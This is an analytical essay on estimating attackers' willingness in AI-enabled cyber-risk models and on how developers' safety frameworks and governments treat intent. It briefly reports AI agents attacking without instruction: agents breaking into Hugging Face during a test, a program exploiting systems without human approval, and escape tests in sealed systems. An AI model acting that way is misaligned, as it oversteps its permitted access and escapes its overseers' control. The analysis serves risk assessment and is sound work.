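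Each of these formulas includes a term for willingness but leaves out its causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which can include those causes too. Each node in a network stands for a variable, and arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. The modeller gives each node a set of possible states and specifies how likely each state is, given the states of the nodes that influence it. When new evidence arrives, software updates the probabilities throughout the network.

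Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example, with nodes for such things as the attacker's profile, how well the AI writes and how often defences catch the messages. A modeller could add a node for intent in the same way. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of being at war in a given year, and would release a worm with probability 40% in wartime and 1% in peacetime. Its overall willingness is:

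(0.05 × 0.40) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 2.95%

That is almost exactly the 3% that Halstead and Righetti give for the most capable states, but unlike a single number, the network also lets the modeller work out how new information changes the estimates. If war breaks out, the modeller changes one node and willingness rises to 40%. The modeller can also reason from an attack back to its likely cause. If a worm from this state appeared before anyone knew whether the state was at war, the probability that it was at war would rise from 5% to 68%.

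A network can also account for the fact that an actor with no recorded attacks may be either unwilling or unable to attack. For example, an actor might have a 50% chance of being capable and, independently, a 50% chance of being willing, and be certain to have attacked by now if it were both. After a period with no attack, the chance that it is willing falls to one in three. If investigators then learn that it was capable all along, the chance falls to zero. If they instead learn that it never had the means, the chance returns to 50%, because it could not have attacked even if it had been willing.

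Data on intent are scarce, so the network will need expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. For example, an estimate of 4% a year with the weight of 25 years of data counts as one attack in 25 years. If the actor was capable for eight more years but did not attack, the estimate would fall to one in 33, or 3%. With the weight of 200 years, it would fall only to 3.8%. The modeller's choice of weight therefore largely determines how much the actor's record can change the estimate.

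Murray and colleagues also represent their models as Bayesian networks, though without a node for willingness. Jackson and colleagues note that such networks often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Someone also has to keep the network up to date, and much of the available data comes from security companies that may exaggerate threats to increase demand. For intent, the main weakness is that the 40% in the example is invented, and drawing an arrow from war to intent doesn't show whether the real figure is 40% or 4%.

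### How class size affects willingness

GovAI's W depends on the size of the class, as Halstead and Righetti acknowledge, so it doesn't show how willing each member is. If the N members of a class decide independently and are equally willing, the willingness of each one is:

w = 1 − (1 − W)^(1/N)

The table applies this to the survey's estimates of class size and to the three sets of medians.

| Class | Members | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
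|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 1 million | 1 in 217,000 | 1 in 434,000 | 1 in 217,000 |
| TA2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 5,270 to 52,700 | 1 in 5,270 to 52,700 | 1 in 2,170 to 21,700 |
| TA3 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 2,450 to 24,500 | 1 in 110 to 1,090 | 1 in 44 to 435 |
| TA4 | 10 to 50 | 1 in 245 to 1,225 | 1 in 12 to 60 | 1 in 51 to 250 |
| TA5 | 5 | 1 in 165 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 98 |

By the authors' median estimates, class willingness falls from 99% for hobbyists to 3% for the most capable states. But a single one of those states has a yearly willingness of 0.6%, about 1,300 times that of a single hobbyist. By the superforecasters' medians, criminal and terrorist groups may instead be the most willing actors.

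A state has wars to fight, and treating it as one actor combines the decisions of everyone who works for it, so a higher estimated willingness for states does not mean that governments are more reckless than hobbyists. If each of the five states had 100 teams that could decide on their own, the same 3% would imply a willingness of about 1 in 16,400 per team.

Class size also affects Halstead and Righetti's estimate of how willing TA3 groups are. They start from the rate at which individuals released destructive worms before 2005 and divide it by 10 to 100, reasoning that there are that many times more individuals than groups. This gives a yearly risk of roughly 2% to 17%. But by the survey's estimates there are a million hobbyists and at most 1,000 groups, so the ratio is at least 1,000, and the same reasoning would give a risk well below 1%.

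### A quarter of a class, or a one in four chance

There is a less obvious problem in the multiplication itself. Halstead and Righetti assume that all members of a class are equally capable, so a capability of 25% means a one in four chance that the whole class can do it. In their AI scenario, however, 25% is a share. A quarter of individual professionals can develop elite exploits and the rest can't. If capability and willingness are unrelated and only a small fraction of the class is willing, the probability that at least one member is both willing and able is approximately:

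p = 1 − (1 − W)^c

Here c is the share of the class that is capable. For individual professionals, W is 85% and c is 25%, so the result is 38%. Multiplying W by c would give 21%.

The gap can be far larger for hobbyists. Suppose AI enabled 2% of them to carry out the whole attack. Multiplying by a willingness of 99% gives a 2% chance of an attack. If the 99% means that 4.6 hobbyists are willing on average, the chance is 8.8%. If 1,000 of the million are willing, about 20 of them would also be able to attack, so an attack is practically certain. For a $10 billion worm, the expected damage in these three cases is $200 million, $880 million and about $10 billion.

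The estimated probability that at least one hobbyist would be willing to attack is 98% to 100%, a range that fits both an expected 4.6 willing hobbyists and an expected 1,000. To estimate the effect of AI, it would be much more useful to ask survey respondents how many hobbyists would attack than whether at least one would.

Capability and willingness may also be related. Professional hackers with good jobs have more to lose than beginners, which would make the people best able to use AI less willing to attack. But developing an exploit in the scenario takes three months of full-time work, which only someone who badly wants one is likely to do.

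### When AI moves people into a higher class

Suppose AI enabled 10,000 hobbyists to do what TA3 groups do now, and a modeller moved them into TA3. The new class willingness depends on what the modeller assumes about their motives:

| Assumption about the newcomers | Willingness of the enlarged TA3 class |
|---|---|
| Class willingness stays the same | 4% |
| They keep the average hobbyist's willingness | 8% |
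| They are ten times as willing as the average hobbyist | 39% |
| They are as willing as existing TA3 groups | 36% to 98% |

The first assumption is wrong, since it implies that 10,000 extra attackers add no risk. The last is also hard to defend, because people don't take on a criminal gang's motives when they get better software. The second is the natural starting point, but the third is worth testing because hobbyists who use AI this way might well be more determined than the average hobbyist.

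Halstead and Righetti avoid this error by leaving people in their original class and raising that class's capability, so the motives assigned to each class still match the people in it. If a modeller instead measured AI's effect by counting how many actors can now mount OC3 operations, then applied the old TA3 willingness to them, the result would be wrong even if the count were perfect.

### Attackers who influence one another

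Multiplying the five brackets in GovAI's formula is valid only if the classes decide independently. They may not, since one war could draw in several states and a successful worm could inspire imitators. But this matters little for the chance of a first attack, which lies between the largest single class's probability and the sum of all five, however closely the decisions are linked. Using GovAI's median estimates for the case without better AI, those limits are 2.9% and 4.3%, compared with 4.2% if the classes are independent.

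Correlation between actors in the same class matters more when a modeller works out each actor's willingness. If the five most capable states decide independently, a class willingness of 3% means about 0.6% for each. If a war involving all five would lead each of them to release a worm, and nothing else would, each has a willingness of 3%. Both cases have the same chance of at least one attack, but the second would involve five worms at once.

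The model would not count the other four. Halstead and Righetti include only the first attack in a year because it would change the later ones, by prompting better security or inspiring copycats, in ways they found too hard to model. They add that AI companies' safety policies are meant for sudden disasters that could happen before society responds. Counting only the first attack is sensible for a rare attack by a state, but much less suitable if AI gives many individuals the means, because 20 willing and able hobbyists would then count the same as one. Twenty worms would probably do more damage than one, though not 20 times as much, since many would hit the same machines and users would install patches.

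The model also uses the same damage figure for every class of attacker. A hobbyist who wants recognition might write a worm that does much less harm than one from a state at war, or might take less care to limit its spread.

All these willingness terms cover only human decisions, so they leave out attacks that AI agents carry out without instruction. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

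### Attackers who respond to AI and to defences

Halstead and Righetti assume that attackers' willingness is the same with and without better AI. But if exploits became so cheap that states had no reason to save them for espionage, willingness would rise along with capability. In the case where AI only writes exploits, doubling the willingness of TA4 and TA5 raises the marginal risk from $190 million to about $580 million a year, using the paper's median estimates. In the case where AI completes the worm, the same change raises the marginal risk by only about 15%, because lone professionals account for most of the increase there. Assuming fixed willingness could therefore understate the risk most for AI that is good at writing exploits but not at the other steps.

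They also assume that defenders don't benefit from AI. If defenders used it to find and patch flaws faster, fewer attackers would succeed and each worm would do less damage. Some attackers might then decide that a worm wasn't worth releasing, which would also lower willingness.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a broader version of this objection in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), which criticised a formula used to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure. The formula calculates risk by multiplying the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage if it does (consequence). GovAI's model closely resembles this formula.

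One of Cox's criticisms is that the product of three averages is wrong when the factors are correlated. The earlier example of a state at war shows how large the error can be. Suppose a wartime worm would cause $30 billion in damage and a peacetime one $2 billion. The expected damage is:

(0.05 × 0.40 × $30 billion) + (0.95 × 0.01 × $2 billion) = about $620 million a year

Multiplying the average willingness (2.95%) by the average damage ($3.4 billion) gives about $100 million. This understates the risk by five-sixths because this state is most willing to attack when its worm would do the most harm.

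Cox also objected to estimating the actions of intelligent opponents in the same way as the weather. An attacker can see which targets are well protected and choose others, so the threat estimate changes as soon as the defender acts on it. Cox preferred that defenders work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choose a defence on that basis.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

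Working out a best response requires knowing what the attacker wants, which defenders rarely do. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) keeps the attacker's choice in the model but treats it as uncertain. The defender models the attacker's decision using a range of possible values for the attacker's goals and beliefs. A computer draws many sets of values from those ranges and works out what an attacker with each set would do. The defender's estimate of willingness is the share of these simulated attackers that attack.

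For a worm, a simple version would be:

W = the probability that s × B > K + L

B is what the attacker gains if the worm works, and s is the attacker's estimate of the chance that it will. K is the value of the other uses the attacker gives up by using up the exploit, and L is the expected loss from punishment or retaliation.

Suppose the defender thinks B could be anything from zero to $100 million, with every value equally likely. The worm has a 50% chance of working, the exploit is worth $7 million for other uses (K), and the expected punishment costs the attacker $40 million. The attacker releases the worm only if B is more than $94 million, so willingness is 6%. If AI makes exploits so easy to replace that K falls to zero, B needs to be more than only $80 million, and willingness rises to 20%. If better patching then cuts the chance of success to 40%, B must be more than $100 million,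 so willingness falls to zero.

This approach answers Cox's objection about adaptive attackers, because the model now calculates willingness, which changes with both AI and defence. It can also directly use evidence on exploit prices, ransom income and arrests. But the result still depends on guesses about motives. If B could be as high as $200 million, the first answer would be 53% instead of 6%. The method also works best for attackers who weigh gains against losses, and several early worm writers apparently had little idea what their worms would do. A modeller can allow for mistaken beliefs, but only by making more guesses.

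Halstead and Righetti give good reasons for keeping models simple. They cite evidence that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse. Extra parameters are also likely to be correlated, which magnifies errors, and they give the modeller more choices that outsiders find hard to check. Treating willingness as fixed is therefore defensible for a rough estimate of total risk, but it is a poor basis for comparing defences, because a measure that worked by discouraging attackers would appear to achieve nothing.

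## How AI developers and governments treat attackers' intent

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The level of ability that triggers action is called a threshold. Nearly all cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. The companies assume that somebody would misuse it, and they seldom base release decisions on an estimate of how many people would attack with it. Government threat assessments cover intent more openly, though usually in a word or two.

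### Thresholds based on ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws. It rates a model Critical if the model can build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

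OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it meets five criteria: the path to severe harm must be plausible, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of the criteria covers whether anyone would want to cause the harm. OpenAI comes closest to discussing intent when it explains the Critical threshold, saying that exploits for all software "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors". That argument requires only one willing attacker, so OpenAI doesn't need to estimate how many there are.

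In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the company's Astra model its first Critical rating. OpenAI said it gave this rating because Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

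Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. The table shows some of these thresholds, along with the attacker's skill where the company or Jackson and colleagues specify it.

| Framework | What the model must do | Attacker's skill | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | Not specified | Assumed |
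| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | High | Implied by "expected harm" |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company, exploit zero-days before defenders can patch them, or run large-scale scams, all automatically | High | Assumed |
| Amazon | Let the attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Moderate | Assumed |
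| Microsoft, "High" level | Help the attacker carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium | Assumed |
| Magic | Make it at least ten times cheaper to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure | Expert | Assumed, since the attacker is "malicious" |

Google DeepMind's threshold differs from the others because it uses expected harm. Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is, so applying the threshold requires at least a rough guess about who would attack. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argues in its threat reports that intent is now the main difference between states and smaller groups. If so, a threshold based on ability leaves out the main difference between attackers.

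Jackson and colleagues mainly criticize these thresholds for being yes-or-no cut-offs with no probabilities. They also object to undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and say that companies often don't specify whether they are assessing what a novice or an expert could do with a model.

### What the assumption hides

Treating willingness as certain can make two different models look equally dangerous. Suppose one model lets any individual professional launch a data-damaging worm, while another lets only organised groups do so. Halstead and Righetti put willingness at 85% for individual professionals and 4% for organised groups. If a worm causes $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $8.5 billion a year from the first model and $0.4 billion from the second, yet both could cross the same threshold.

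The superforecasters in their survey gave 99% and 90%, which would make the two figures $9.9 billion and $9 billion. By those estimates, a company would lose almost nothing by ignoring willingness. So whether the shortcut is a serious mistake depends on how willing organised groups are, which is one of the questions the survey's respondents and authors disagreed on most.

### Documents that mention probability or motive

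OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, comes closer to estimating willingness. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of cyber harm, and the probability must depend partly on whether anyone attacks. But the framework's three cyber tiers again describe what a model can do, and they include no figure for how likely an attack is.

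OpenAI's two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. NotPetya, which caused roughly $10 billion in damage, would meet the newer definition but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's. Even if OpenAI were certain that someone would release another NotPetya, the attack would not count as severe harm under that framework.

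The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among possible sources of risk. However, it allows developers to express their risk estimates in words, so a company can consider motive without giving a probability.

The US standards agency NIST recommends in its draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, that developers describe who might misuse a model and how. This description is useful, but developers still have to judge how likely those attackers are to act.

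### Government threat assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rated attackers' intent in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024). It rated intent as "high" for the most capable states, as it did for a second group made up of other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised criminals. It rated the intent of less skilled hackers, including hacktivists, as "opportunistic".

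These ratings describe a general readiness to attack. North Korea's intent to steal cryptocurrency is plainly high, but that is weak evidence of whether it would release another worm. The NCSC also put states and criminal gangs in one group, though their reasons for holding back are quite different.

In 2024, the NCSC said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, which in British intelligence assessments means a probability of about 95% or more. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), it again judged that attacks would almost certainly become more frequent and intense, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Google's November 2026 report on exploit_agent, the program that used patches to break into systems without human approval, may contradict the second judgement, depending on how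 much of an attack has to be automated and what counts as advanced.

The phrases apply to the overall trend, which combines attackers' intent with their capability. The NCSC draws partly on classified intelligence, so it may well know more about states' intentions than any academic does. But it doesn't publish the evidence behind each judgement, so outsiders can't check its ratings. They also can't convert "high" into a number for a risk model.

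In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). This forecast is about when the tools will exist, and defenders can prepare for that without knowing who will use them.

### The case for including attackers' behaviour

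Risk assessors in other fields usually identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and estimate the consequences. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that tests of AI models cover the first step and only part of the second. A test can show that a model does a task reliably, but attackers may have no use for that task.

They propose four questions to assess whether attackers will adopt a new AI tool: does it cut the cost of attacks, does it let attackers reach many more victims, can people with little skill use it, and does it help attackers avoid defences? They would then judge the consequences by looking at who is likely to use the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many more people could carry out attacks.

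Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made fluent emails easy to write. Another count fell sharply that year, apparently because a provider of free web addresses closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages look suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing an AI model's emails are would measure a quality these scammers don't want.

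The example is a good warning against equating ability with harm, but the evidence behind it is weak. A count of phishing attacks can't show whether AI made each attack more successful, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may just have been slow to adopt AI. The evidence of AI misuse since 2025 fits slow adoption fairly well.

Their four questions are also better suited to ordinary crime than to worms. A ransomware gang already wants to attack, so the only uncertainty is whether it will use AI. With a data-damaging worm, the larger uncertainty is whether anyone who becomes able to release one will want to. Making the tool cheaper or easier to use resolves that uncertainty only for people who were held back by cost or difficulty.

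### The case for leaving it out

The practical objection to relying on intent is that it is hard to measure. A company can run the same ability tests on every new model, but the willingness estimates in GovAI's survey varied enormously for every class of attacker. With estimates that far apart, a company that wanted to release a model could find an expert to support almost any number. OpenAI also points out that past experience is a limited guide to new kinds of harm, and significant safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened.

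An attacker's intent can also change faster than a company can respond. A state that would not release a worm in peacetime might do so in the first week of a war. A developer that had relied on the state's restraint when releasing a model would then have to withdraw the model or add safeguards after an attack had already become more likely.

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so attackers' willingness matters for as long as people can use the model. If the chance of an attack is 3% a year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 26%. Better defences would probably lower the risk over that time, and Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers may have reason to count only the damage in the first 6 to 12 months after release. That would make willingness easier to judge, but it would leave out most of the consequences of being unable to withdraw the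 model.

The argument is weaker for models available only through the developer's own service. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, argues that cyber misuse of such models is a relatively low-stakes problem, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. This is reasonable for theft and extortion, where attackers try repeatedly and some get caught. It is less reassuring for worms, because one like WannaCry can spread around the world within hours, and withdrawing a model does not stop an exploit it has already written.

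These are good reasons not to accept a dangerous model just because attackers' estimated willingness to misuse it is low. But they don't justify ignoring intent when a company chooses its safeguards, because most safeguards work only on some attackers.

### Vetted access and the threat of punishment

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that people won't misuse a dangerous model: that users can't get harmful help from it, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access won't use it for severe harm. The last, which OpenAI calls "trust-based access", depends on whether users are willing to cause harm. So although OpenAI left intent out when it set the threshold, it has to judge intent when it relies on this argument to decide who may use the model.

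In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model with a Critical rating, to selected customers in a programme for authorised security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

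To support a claim that customers can be trusted, OpenAI's framework suggests identity checks, established customer relationships and gradual expansion of access while the company watches for abuse. Gradual expansion can't rule out rare misuse. Even if the first 100 customers all behave well, up to 3% of similar customers could still be willing to misuse the model, at 95% confidence. Identity checks probably help more, because they exclude people with no legitimate reason for access and make misuse traceable.

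Traceability deters only people who can be punished. An employee of a security company could lose their career or go to prison, but a military hacker working under government orders has little to fear from a foreign court. Vetting also doesn't help much if an attacker takes over a trusted customer's account or uses stolen API keys. The hacktivist who attacked European political groups used stolen keys. The developer of an open-weight model has no customers to vet and no records to trace.

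OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This makes sense if attackers blocked by OpenAI's safeguards would switch to the other model. A determined gang probably would, but an impulsive amateur might give up after the first refusal, so relaxing the safeguards could still add to the risk.

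OpenAI has better evidence about its models' behaviour than about its users' intentions. Since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it has added safeguards against models that attack without being told to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape from sealed systems. OpenAI can repeat these tests as often as it likes, which it could never do with human attackers.

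### Safeguards or a head start for defenders

In the first wave of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked how release policies would affect the chance of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage in their AI scenario. Respondents compared two policies with an open-weight release that had no safeguards.

The first policy allows access to the model only through the company's service. The company trains the model to refuse to find flaws or write exploits, adds protection against attempts to trick it, and secures it well enough to resist moderate efforts by individual hackers to steal it. The second policy keeps these protections for only four months, during which Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted organisations that search for flaws can use a version without refusals. The company then releases the model openly.

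The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either policy would reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect.

They generally thought that refusals and monitoring would work best against hobbyists and individual professionals, while more skilled attackers would find ways around them. Some said it would still be hard to tell attackers from legitimate researchers. Many worried that a sophisticated group would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others, including the people the safeguards had stopped.

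The value of such safeguards therefore depends on how willing the more skilled attackers are. Suppose AI could help with the whole worm, and safeguards stopped every individual professional but nobody more skilled. With the authors' median estimates, a $10 billion worm and the earlier assumptions about capability, the risk added by AI would fall from about $2.1 billion a year to about $0.1 billion. With the superforecasters' estimates, it would fall only from about $2.5 billion to $0.9 billion, because they think organised groups are far more willing. A company could rely mainly on refusals if it shares the authors' view, but would also need safeguards that work on criminal gangs if it shares the superforecasters' view.

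The value of a head start for defenders depends much less on attackers' intent, because patches protect computers against hobbyists and states alike. The respondents' doubts were mostly practical. Many thought four months was too short, since defenders might have a large number of flaws to fix and wouldn't know which to fix first. Some argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit, because attackers could keep using the model to develop new attacks.

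Anthropic's first release of Claude Mythos Preview was more cautious than the policy in the survey. The company did not plan an open release after four months, though it gave access to roughly 150 vetted defender organisations rather than the survey's seven. More organisations can find and fix more flaws, but each one adds employees whose intentions Anthropic has to trust and accounts that attackers could steal.
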